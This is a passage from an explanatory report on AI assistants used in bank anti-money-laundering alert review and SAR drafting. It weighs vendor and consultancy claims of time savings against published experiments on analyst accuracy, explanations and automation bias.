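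The analyst can also ask the assistant for more information. *Co-Investigator AI*, the 2025 paper on drafting SARs, describes a system that searches news, sanctions lists and official advisories when an investigator has a question, such as whether someone has links to a high-risk country. In the café case, it would be useful for the analyst to ask for the card takings if the summary left them out.

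The analyst then accepts, changes or overrules the assistant's recommendation. Sigma360's tool shows the strength of the match, a risk score and the reasons for the recommendation, and a dashboard counts how often analysts overrule it. FIS logs the recommendation, its reasoning and the analyst's final decision. Unless a bank also records which sources the analyst opened and for how long, its records will look much the same whether the analyst spent ten minutes or ten seconds checking a recommendation before accepting it.

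The consultancy McKinsey published two reports on AI agents in October 2026, and both leave the judgement to people. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, agents in the report on transaction monitoring gather evidence and make recommendations, while people assess the findings, deal with gaps in the information and answer for the decision. Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's former chief compliance officer, says in the report that "all judgments remain with our team".

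The other report, mostly about checks on customers' identity and background, gives a reason for this division. According to *McKinsey*, an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF, AI did better on tasks that are easy to verify with data. It did worse at judging whether behaviour was plausible, whether information about a customer's wealth was consistent, and whether bad news concerned the right person.

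At triage, the analyst mostly has to judge plausibility, such as whether a café could double its cash takings in June. The agents from FIS and Genpact check the parts of a case that can be verified, but they also suggest whether the activity is plausible, and the analyst reads that suggestion before making a judgement.

### Drafting the suspicious activity report

If the café's case ends in a SAR, someone has to write the narrative. *Co-Investigator AI* reports that a single language model invented events in complex cases, and divides the work among several agents instead.

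1. Software turns the alert, transactions and customer records into structured summaries. A separate model masks names and other confidential details before the text reaches an outside language model.
2. A crime-type detector looks for broad red flags and ranks the possible offences, each with a confidence score.
3. A planning agent uses this ranking to choose among seven specialist agents. They cover transaction fraud, the volume and speed of payments, country risk, customers' messages, unusual locations, signs of account misuse and disputed payments. Another agent searches outside sources.
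4. A narrative agent combines the findings into a draft, and the system restores the masked details.
5. An automated checker compares amounts, dates, places and identities with the original data. It also looks for specialist findings that the draft left out and for elements that the rules require.
6. An analyst edits the draft, and the system uses the corrections in later rounds.

The checker combines fixed rules with a language model's assessment. It can catch some omissions, which most checks on alert summaries cannot, but only when the draft leaves out something another part of the system has found. If the planning agent never starts the agent for disputed payments, there is no finding on disputes for the draft to omit. The checker also compares new drafts with previously approved narratives, which keeps the style consistent but could carry over habits from those narratives, good or bad.

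The paper concludes that the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators around 61% of their time. Both figures come from the opinion scores of six experienced investigators at a large financial technology company, who rated the drafts from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52, which is 70% of 5, and efficiency averaged 3.06, which is 61%.

A rating of 3.06 out of 5 is barely above the middle of the scale, and it doesn't measure time. By the same conversion, a draft that all six raters gave the lowest possible score would have saved 20% of their time. The 70% likewise doesn't mean that 30% of the necessary facts were missing, and any missing facts could have been the most important ones or trivial. Elsewhere in the table, a perfect average for spotting unusual locations becomes "100%", which the paper describes as perfect accuracy.

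The paper does not state how many drafts the six people rated, and the raters had no human-written drafts for comparison. It also thanks the company's investigations team for helping to shape the system. If the raters came from that team, some of them were judging a tool they had helped to shape.

In a separate automated test, software and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the drafts by their similarity to narratives that investigators had written. The paper describes the scores as consistently high but doesn't report them. Similarity is also an imperfect standard, because a draft that improves on the original narrative could lose points.

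Measuring the time saved would not be hard. *Co-Investigator AI* cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes. Because the range is so wide, the company would need to time comparable cases with and without a draft, and include the time spent correcting the draft.

The evaluation also left out the people SARs are written for. McKinsey claims that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists. It says they were also more consistent, because agents use the same structure and transaction periods across cases. Consistency should help police investigators who read many reports find dates and account numbers quickly, but uniform text could make it harder to see what was unusual about a case. If every narrative about cash mentions possible structuring in the same words, a search for those words will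 return the café along with thousands of weaker cases.

Neither McKinsey's checklist comparison nor the ratings in *Co-Investigator AI* can settle this. Someone would have to give police investigators both kinds of report on similar cases and see which kind led them to useful evidence sooner.

Banks already have an incentive to file defensively, and the hours each report takes are one of the few things holding them back. If an assistant can draft a report in minutes, a bank may well file on the café just to be safe. The police would then receive more reports, all complete and well organised, but the average report would be based on weaker suspicion.

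### Measured, projected and advertised savings

Vendors, banks and consultants publish very different figures for the time an assistant saves. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* puts the gain from AI that only supports investigators at 15 to 20%. The figures for agents are much higher.

| Claim | Reported by | Kind of figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% less human processing time per investigation | The Tribune, on McKinsey | Measured, according to McKinsey | Experience with unnamed banks |
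| 15–20% higher productivity with supporting tools | McKinsey | Apparently measured | No sample or method given |
| Over 90% less time on Level 1 reviews, about 98% on Level 2 and over 80% on SAR narratives | FIS, on Amalgamated | Projected | Current workflows set against the agent's expected abilities |
| Up to 80% less handling time | The Paypers, on Genpact | Projected | The vendor's expectation, which varies by client |
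| Five minutes per alert cut to about one | PYMNTS, on Flagright | Advertised | An interview with the co-founder |
| Up to 90% fewer manual match reviews | Help Net Security, on Sigma360 | Advertised | A product launch, for name screening |
| 61% of drafting time saved | *Co-Investigator AI* | Opinion rating | Six investigators' average score of 3.06 out of 5 |

Starling's 17 seconds doesn't belong in the table because it is only the agent's own time. Calculating the time saved also requires knowing how long people used to spend on an alert and how long they still spend checking the agent's work, and Starling has published neither figure.

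The highest projection, a 98% cut in investigation time, is hard to reconcile with FIS's own account of the problem. FIS cites an estimate by AnChain.AI, another vendor, that analysts spend 40 to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If the agent did all the assembling in a five-hour Level 2 investigation, two to three hours of work would remain, whereas a 98% cut would leave six minutes.

Amalgamated's investigators may spend far more of their time on assembly and paperwork than the estimate suggests. If they don't, the agent must also be doing nearly all of the analysis, and six minutes would have to be enough for a person to understand a complex case and disagree with the agent. FIS says the agent frees investigators for cases that need more judgement, but escalated cases should need the most judgement.

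The Paypers noted in October that Amalgamated's figures were projections, not results from live use. In late November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still described the 98% figure as a projection by FIS and the bank. FIS's announcement in May was even less precise, promising to cut investigations from days to minutes in one place and from hours to minutes in another. An investigation can last days because it sits in a queue, so finishing it sooner need not reduce anyone's work.

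McKinsey's 40% figure is more believable, partly because it is smaller and describes what banks have already achieved. It corresponds to about 67% more investigations per hour of human work. According to CafeF, McKinsey says its financial-crime projects in general have roughly doubled productivity with equal or better quality, mostly at European banks in 2025 and 2026. But McKinsey advises banks on such projects, and its reports are most likely to feature successful clients. For alert investigations, the quality claim covers only completeness against a checklist.

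Results from other industries also suggest some caution. FinTech Global's *Why agentic AI is the next frontier in AML* (2026) cites a survey of 951 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 37% had aimed to cut costs by 11 to 20% with AI. Of the companies that measured the outcome, nearly 40% cut them by 10% or less. The survey wasn't specific to banks or money laundering, but it shows how often measured savings fall short of planned ones.

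### How many banks use agents, and how much review will they keep?

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on the question asked. FinTech Global also reports a survey by the vendor ComplyAdvantage in which 99% of respondents were using or evaluating AI for customer screening and transaction monitoring. Because this figure includes respondents who were only evaluating AI, it could count a bank that had seen just one product demonstration.

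Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025) asked 125 banks and similar institutions more detailed questions. The report carries the branding of Hawk, which sells such software, so it isn't disinterested either. Just over a fifth of respondents had AI in regular operation for transaction monitoring, counting conventional detection models, and 21% used AI agents for case management and investigations. The share using agents has probably risen since 2025.

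Twenty-eight percent of respondents said generative AI, the kind that writes text, had significantly changed how teams work, while 47% saw little or no effect. Faster triage and investigation was among the most common benefits of AI as a whole. However, 69% did not place better report generation, including SARs, among the top five benefits, even though many expected AI agents to transform SAR drafting.

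The same survey suggests that banks worry more about the assistant's mistakes than about their own staff missing them. Sixty-one percent of respondents ranked invented information as the biggest risk of generative AI, but 74% left staff over-reliance on generated content out of their top five. Most respondents worked in risk or technology, so probably few of them would rely on this content in their own work. Over half of respondents expected AI agents to reduce headcount in financial-crime teams, though most of these expected only a moderate reduction.

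Banks have a financial reason to reduce human review further. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports McKinsey's cost breakdown for an agent doing a customer-service task in banking. Human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the running cost, and the language model's computing makes up 20 to 25%. If the proportions are similar for alerts, making the model cheaper would save little, and the largest saving would come from checking less of the agent's work. McKinsey lists checking samples instead of every output among the ways to cut costs by more than half, but adds that in regulated work this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

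McKinsey's own reliability figures support that caution. In the evaluations it reviewed, agents gave the same answer to the same input 72 to 100% of the time, so at worst about one run in four produced a different answer. One bank had set its minimum consistency at 70% for customer onboarding. An agent this inconsistent might close the café's case on one run and escalate it on the next. A bank that runs the agent once per alert and checks only a sample would usually miss the inconsistency.

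## Do assistants make analysts faster, and are their decisions as good?

To find out whether an assistant helps, a bank must compare similar cases with and without it, measuring both how long analysts take and how often they decide correctly. Vendors mostly publish figures on time. For example, Nasdaq Verafin says testers of its agents cut the work of reviewing sanctions alerts by more than 80%, according to PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*. That figure doesn't measure whether the testers' decisions were correct.

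Controlled experiments with financial-crime staff are rare. Anti-money-laundering staff used a language model in a recent one, and card-fraud analysts used a risk score and feature attributions in two older ones. None of the three involved transaction-monitoring alerts.

### Four tasks at a Georgian bank

The closest experiment to alert review comes from a master's dissertation. Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, recruited 52 of the roughly 60 anti-money-laundering staff at a bank in Georgia. According to the methods chapter, each of them did four tasks:

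1. summarise a client's contract written in Slovak;
2. write a short English profile of a company from a Russian document;
3. find bad news about a company in a set of English articles;
4. check the background of a person who wants to open an account.

Half the staff used a chatbot built on a language model for tasks 1 and 3, and worked manually on tasks 2 and 4. The other half did the reverse, so a fast or careful person affected the averages for both methods.

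| Average per task | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.46 minutes | 13.76 minutes |
| Accuracy (correct findings and completeness) | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Corrections needed after review | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.20 | 4.23 |

The chatbot cut the average time staff took on these tasks by 52%, which is closer to the 40% McKinsey reports from banks than to the 80 to 98% vendors project. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points, so the staff's decisions on these tasks were probably no worse with the chatbot.

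It is unclear how far this applies to alerts, because none of the tasks started with an alert or ended in a disposition. The news search is the closest, since an analyst might do the same for the café's owners. The question of whether the café's June deposits are suspicious also often lacks the fairly clear right answer that a contract summary has.

Two of the tasks also involved foreign-language documents, where a language model can save time just by translating. Participants valued this help. Bagashvili doesn't break the results down by task, and the average saving would be the same if the chatbot had saved 29 minutes on each foreign-language document and nothing on the two English tasks. A bank whose records are all in one language might save much less.

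It is not entirely clear what the staff did. The methods chapter describes a crossover with four tasks, but the abstract describes five tasks and two separate groups, one with the chatbot and one without. The timetable also lists an AI group in October and a non-AI group in November. The crossover is more likely, because the results table contains 104 observations with the chatbot and 104 without. That is what 52 people would produce by doing two tasks with the chatbot and two without, whereas two groups of 26 doing five tasks would produce 130 each.

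The statistical tests have a related problem. Bagashvili compared 104 pairs of results, each with one result from working with the chatbot and one from working without it, and treated the pairs as independent, although each person contributed two. If one person's two pairs tend to resemble each other, the data contain less information than the tests assume. The reported p-value for accuracy is 0.012, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 1% of the time if the chatbot had no effect. In the worst case, where a person's second pair adds no new information, the p-value rises to about 0.08.

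The analysis also has an error in the other direction. Nobody did the same task both with and without the assistant, so each pair compares two different tasks, and differences in their difficulty add noise that a better analysis would remove. The accuracy gain might therefore remain or disappear in that analysis, but the time saving is so large that it would easily remain.

Bagashvili also doesn't say who scored the summaries, or whether the scorers knew which ones came from the chatbot. This matters because a fluent summary can look more complete than it is.

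Slower work tended to be more accurate when people used the chatbot (a correlation of 0.44), but the link was weak without it (0.16). Perhaps the slower people were checking the chatbot's output. One participant complained that such tools sometimes lose context and take extra effort to correct. If checking explains the link, pressing staff to work even faster would reduce accuracy. But the correlation mixes four different tasks, so it may only mean that people scored better on the longer ones.

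The dissertation also presents the chatbot as an equaliser, because neither age nor experience predicted how well people did with it. If experienced staff had been better at the manual tasks, equal results with the chatbot would mean that juniors gained more from it. But Bagashvili analysed only the results with the chatbot, so we can't tell whether experienced staff had an advantage without it.

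### Card-fraud analysts with and without a score

Card fraud has an advantage for researchers. Cardholders dispute charges they didn't make, so a merchant eventually learns which orders were fraudulent.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used this in an experiment with three professional analysts and real orders from an online retailer. A fraud model had already scored the orders, and the researchers chose only those in the middle range, where the model was unsure. They also adjusted the sample so that half the orders were fraudulent. The analysts could accept or decline each order, and they worked in three stages:

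1. They saw only the order data, such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last purchase.
2. They saw the data and the model's score.
3. They saw the data, the score and an explanation of the score.

The explanation listed the six features that had affected the score most, named in plain language. It showed features that pointed towards fraud in red and those that pointed away from it in green. The researchers tried three attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter.

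| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. The score made them about 15 seconds faster per order, but their accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy.

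The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. The fall in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 10% level that Jesus and colleagues used but not at the more common 5% level. The improvement from explanations over the score alone was not significant at either level. All three analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed.

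The three methods, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, often gave different reasons for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their listed features in common, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%. This matters for any bank that has a language model write up attributions, because two alert narratives about the same customer and score could cite mostly different red flags if they were based on different methods.

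### Weighing errors by the money lost

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and three analysts. They made it more like the analysts' real job by restoring the actual fraud rate among uncertain orders (15%) and letting analysts escalate orders to a senior colleague. They also raised the sample to 500 orders for each type of information and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the number of cents in the price or the seconds in the timestamp.

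They also changed the measure of success. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a retailer loses more from some mistakes than from others. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. After studying the retailer's data and consulting the analysts, they set three weights:

- a legitimate order is worth 4 times its price, because a satisfied customer comes back and is likely to spend another 3 times that amount;
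- wrongly declining it loses 0.8 times the price, made up of a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3);
- approving a fraudulent order loses 3 times the price, which covers the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Suppose an analyst reviews two orders of $100, one legitimate and one fraudulent. The possible revenue is $400, all from the legitimate order. Approving both loses $300 (75% of the possible revenue), while declining both loses $80 (20%). Either way the analyst gets one order right and one wrong, so accuracy is 50%, but approving both costs nearly four times as much.

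Order size also matters. If the legitimate order is for $500 instead of $100, the possible revenue is $2,000. Approving both orders still loses $300, which is now 15% of that, while declining both loses $400, or 20%. Approving both is now the better choice, although accuracy is still 50%.

Under these weights, an order is worth declining once its chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. An analyst who follows that rule will deliberately decline many legitimate orders and look inaccurate.

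The table gives the results for all seven kinds of information. Times in the second column include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order, to account for the senior colleague's work. The third column removes that penalty, using the published escalation rates, to approximate the analysts' own time.

| Analysts saw the data and... | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Analysts' own seconds | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Escalated |
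|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 9.5% | 79.2 | 44 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| the score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 38 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| the score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 48 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| the score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 49 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| the score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 42 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| the score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 49 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
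| the score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 53 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds, mostly because the escalation rate fell by more than half. The analysts' own time fell by only about 6 seconds, so a retailer that timed only the first reviewer would have found a far smaller gain.

Accuracy improved significantly with the score, but losses hardly changed. The analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of the fraud, and under these weights declining a legitimate order costs less than approving a fraudulent one. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to losses. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than in any row of the table, but would lose about 13% of possible revenue if fraudulent and legitimate orders were of similar size, which is a worse result than any in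 the table.

Explanations slowed the analysts down again without reducing losses. The delay was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and with either of them the analysts' own time was slightly longer than with the data alone. Interviews suggest that the delay came from checking the explanations. One analyst read them carefully and double-checked them, while another gave up on explanations that made no sense and went faster. At least some analysts may have checked the listed features against the order data more thoroughly than they would at work, so the experiment may exaggerate the delay.

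The analysts felt better informed with the score and explanations. They said they were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27 to 36% with a genuine explanation. Confidence and losses were both highest with LIME, although the difference in losses was not significant. The analysts rated the information as much worse when the explanations were fake, but they didn't escalate more orders, and their losses were about the same as with genuine explanations.

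### Did explanations make analysts miss fraud?

Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone, but only 38 to 41% when they also had a genuine explanation.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the genuine explanations and the score alone, even at a lenient 10% threshold. Each row of the table contains only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the fall from 49% to 38% is about eight missed frauds. Even with the three genuine explanations combined, a simple test on the published rates gives a p-value of roughly 0.13.

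The 30% figure for irrelevant features is harder to dismiss. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the results with fake explanations as very similar to the rest, but the same simple test, comparing them with the score alone, gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, this is the most extreme of five comparisons, so a difference this large is more likely to occur by chance than the p-value suggests.

Another explanation is that the analysts may have become more lenient as they went along, whatever was on the screen. They again started with the data alone, then got the score, then SHAP, and saw the fake explanations last. The share of orders they approved rose from 72% at the start to about 86% at the end. Analysts who approve more orders will miss more fraud and decline fewer legitimate customers, which is what the table shows.

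So the experiment was too small to show whether explanations made analysts miss fraud. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 49% to 39%, it would have needed nearly 400 fraudulent orders for each kind of information, about five times as many as it had.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The score made analysts less accurate in the 2021 experiment and more accurate in the 2022 one. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to the fraud rate and the choice of measure, but each explains only part of the difference.

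The money-weighted measure explains why better accuracy in 2022 didn't reduce losses. It can't explain why accuracy itself moved in opposite directions.

The fraud rate can't explain the difference either, at least arithmetically. If the analysts had made errors at their 2021 rates in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% without the score and 72% with it. At their 2022 error rates in a sample with 50% fraud, it would have been about 65% without the score and 69% with it. The score still lowers accuracy in the first case and raises it in the second.

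The fraud rate could still matter by changing how the analysts behaved. Most uncertain orders in their normal work are legitimate, so an analyst who has learned what a middling score usually means would misread it in a sample where half the orders are fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest something like this, but neither experiment tested it.

The results may also have more ordinary explanations. The 2021 analysts reviewed only 200 orders with the score, and neither the fall in fraud caught nor the rise in legitimate orders declined was statistically significant on its own, so chance may account for much of these changes. In 2022 the analysts could pass difficult orders to a senior colleague, and they had already used the scores and explanations in the earlier experiment.

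In both experiments, analysts were slowest with the data alone and much faster with the score. This result is more certain than either result about accuracy.

### From card fraud to laundering

Amarasinghe and colleagues used a measure that requires knowing which orders were fraudulent. A bank seldom knows which of its closed alerts involved money laundering, so an experiment on past alerts could only measure how often participants agreed with the earlier analysts.

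Even with the right answers, a bank would have to decide how heavily to weigh a wrong closure. The bank doesn't lose the café's $40,000, and most of the harm falls on other people, so any weight is partly a matter of policy. A bank could still test a range of weights, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did to handle their own uncertainty. They recalculated the losses counting a missed fraud as anything from 1 to 6 times the price, and found no significant difference between the kinds of information under any combination of weights they tried.

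Accuracy is an even more misleading measure for alerts. At the 19 American banks that filed about 4 SARs per 100 alerts, an analyst who closed every alert would agree with the bank's decisions about 96% of the time.

A good experiment also needs many alerts, because few are suspicious. If 4 in every 100 alerts lead to a SAR, testing each version of the assistant on 400 suspicious cases would take about 10,000 alerts. A bank could add extra suspicious alerts to a smaller test, as Jesus and colleagues did with fraud, but analysts who see suspicious cases far more often than usual may not behave as they do at work.

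The finding on escalation probably applies best to money-laundering investigations. If an assistant makes Level 1 analysts more confident, they may send fewer cases to Level 2, where most of the saving could occur. The fraud researchers were able to check whether analysts still caught as much fraud. At a bank, the same fall in escalations might mean that analysts were escalating fewer cases unnecessarily, or that they were closing cases like the café's too readily.

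By contrast, the slowdown from explanations may not occur with alert summaries. The card-fraud analysts had all the order data in front of them, so the explanation gave them more to read. An alert summary is meant to replace some of the reading, which should save far more time than a list of six features could. But it also removes a protection, because the card-fraud analysts could always see the facts that an explanation left out, and an analyst who reads a summary in place of the records can't.

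### Experiments that change the written text

Nobody, including Zhang and colleagues at OCBC, seems to have published an experiment in which financial-crime staff review comparable alerts with and without a written summary, or with summaries of different quality. The closest experiments tested written explanations of a model's output on other tasks.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) compared narratives based on SHAP with the usual SHAP charts. Survey respondents answered questions about how a model had reached its decision. Those who read the narratives took longer but understood the model's reasoning better, and those who spent more time reading answered more accurately.

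This supports what OCBC's analysts said about charts being hard to interpret. But three of the four questions tested whether people understood the model, and the fourth tested whether they made the same decision as it did. A person who fully understood a wrong decision and agreed with it would have got full marks, whereas an analyst looking at a false alert on the café should disagree with the model.

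Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked whether well-written explanations help readers make decisions. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explain, in prose, another model's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models, rather than people, then read the explanations, so the results are only weak evidence of what human analysts might do.

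In one of the five experiments, readers estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They chose correctly 41.7% of the time when they had the SHAP values and the model's past performance, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanation, which is not a significant difference. Always choosing the most common range would have been correct 48% of the time, so the task may have been too hard for an explanation to help.

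Written explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that explanations raised readers' confidence, and that the presence of text mattered more than its content. The first experiment only weakly supports this. Confidence rose clearly when readers had both the SHAP values and the performance figures, but the further rise from adding the written explanation was not statistically significant.

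Their last experiment is the most relevant to alert summaries. They gave the forecasting model abnormal data, which made its predictions unreliable, and asked readers whether to trust the result. Readers with a written explanation seemed less likely to notice the problem, because the explanation gave plausible reasons for an unreliable forecast.

Banks also use detection models on customers unlike those in the training data, such as a café that has just opened a terrace. If human analysts react as those language models did, a summary would do the most damage on these alerts, and testing only typical cases would not reveal the problem.

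## When do people follow a wrong summary or recommendation?

Every assistant will get some alerts wrong, and banks count on analysts to notice. Automation bias makes analysts less likely to do so, and it leads to two kinds of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, defines a commission error as acting on a system's wrong output without examining it critically, and an omission error as missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

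Suppose the café really is laundering money. Last June was quiet, card takings have stayed flat, and most of the cash goes abroad two days after each deposit.

- **Commission:** the assistant recommends closing the alert as seasonal trade and links to last June's deposits, which show no seasonal rise. The analyst closes the alert without opening the link.
- **Omission:** the assistant describes the five deposits accurately and recommends nothing, but leaves out the transfers abroad. The analyst sees nothing wrong with the summary, because every sentence in it is true, and closes the alert.

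Unlike a commission error, an omission leaves no claim on the screen for the analyst to check. There is much less evidence about omissions because researchers usually study commission errors, giving people a complete case along with advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

One reason is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers can measure how far advice pulls people with a figure called the weight of advice:

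weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst first thinks there is a 60% chance that the café's deposits are suspicious, sees the assistant's estimate of 20% and settles on 40%, the analyst has moved half of the way towards the assistant's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimates of cancer risk.

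Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction on the screen. The prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did. Giving it some weight can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy, and the experts did better overall with the AI. But they also moved towards predictions that were wrong. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, within the 6 to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who judges the same image twice won't always give the same number.

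Anchoring can also change how much evidence people demand. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw recommendations said yes more readily than those without them, who were cautious about saying yes. Overall performance stayed the same, so a bank that tracked only its analysts' accuracy could miss such a change.

People also follow wrong summaries or recommendations because checking them takes effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which an AI system summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. An explanation is more likely to help if checking it takes less effort than doing the task.

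For the café, an analyst can confirm the $40,000 in seconds by following a link, but checking that the summary omits nothing important takes almost as long as investigating the alert from scratch. Links to the records, like those in FIS's agent, should therefore help analysts catch false statements but do little to reveal omissions. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who searched through text or images sometimes grew tired and looked only at what the AI had highlighted.

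The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half the images. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates no more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger. Of two earlier studies they cite, one found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, and the other found that they relied on it less. Time pressure could make analysts' mistakes worse, but it isn't clear that it makes them more frequent.

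Fluent writing can make advice seem sound enough not to need checking. To test this, researchers need to give people the same recommendation with and without written reasons.

### Forty-eight proposals and 228 evaluators

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) did this in a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises and must screen thousands of applications a year. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes the design in detail.

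The 228 evaluators were 72 people connected with MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 students and recent graduates. They screened 48 proposals on global health and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject one. Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions:

1. without a recommendation;
2. with GPT-4's recommendation on each of five criteria;
3. with the same recommendations and GPT-4's written reasons, around 200 words long.

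All evaluators could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each one. Evaluators who received no recommendation could still open an AI-generated summary, so no group worked entirely without AI.

Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the team had built a prototype. The other two required judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough for outside review. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28.

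The table shows how often the evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's advice, including when they hadn't seen it. For the two kinds of rejection, the figures are the rate without a recommendation plus the published effects.

| GPT-4's advice | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
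| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All advice | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone had by far the larger effect. It raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the reasons added only 2 more. (The conference abstract gives the effect of AI as "19%", but an increase of 19% from 54% would reach only 64%. The working-paper abstract, which Ethical Psychology reproduces, correctly gives it in percentage points.)

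The reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on a matter of judgement, where they raised agreement by about 12 points among both experts and non-experts. If analysts react in the same way, written reasons would have little effect on whether they believe the café's card takings rose, which they can look up. The reasons would have more effect on whether analysts find the June total plausible, which is the main question at triage.

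Reading time may be part of the explanation, along with fluent prose. Reading 200 words takes most people nearly a minute, but the evaluators spent about the same time on each proposal in all three conditions, so those who read the reasons may have had less time for the proposal itself. An analyst with a daily quota of alerts faces a similar trade-off.

The finding also depends on a small number of texts. Judging by the published rates, GPT-4 rejected roughly 17 of the 48 proposals on matters of judgement, and everyone who saw its reasons for a given proposal read the same text. A different set of proposals, or a newer model, might give a noticeably different figure.

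### Did the reasons make good advice or bad advice more persuasive?

Following advice more often is an improvement if the advice is right. The main analysis in the earlier version of the paper sorts GPT-4's advice by type of criterion, not by whether it was correct. The researchers did compare the quality of the evaluators' choices separately, using other judges' ratings of the proposals, but their account of the result has changed:

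- In the earlier version, evaluators who saw only the recommendation chose better proposals than either of the other groups.
- In the conference version, both groups with recommendations did better than the group without, and the reasons added nothing.
- A 2026 revision, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that recommendations alone improved decisions and recommendations with reasons did not.

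These versions leave it unclear whether advice with reasons is better than no advice. Adding reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone in any of them.

In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for wrong advice. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal that experts rated highly, evaluators followed the recommendation about 20% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and about 60% of the time if they also saw the reasons.

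Ayoubi didn't mention how many proposals this result covers. GPT-4 rejected only 28, and only some of those can have been good, so a few unusually persuasive texts could account for much of the difference. The difference is also far larger than the 12-point effect on all judgement-based rejections.

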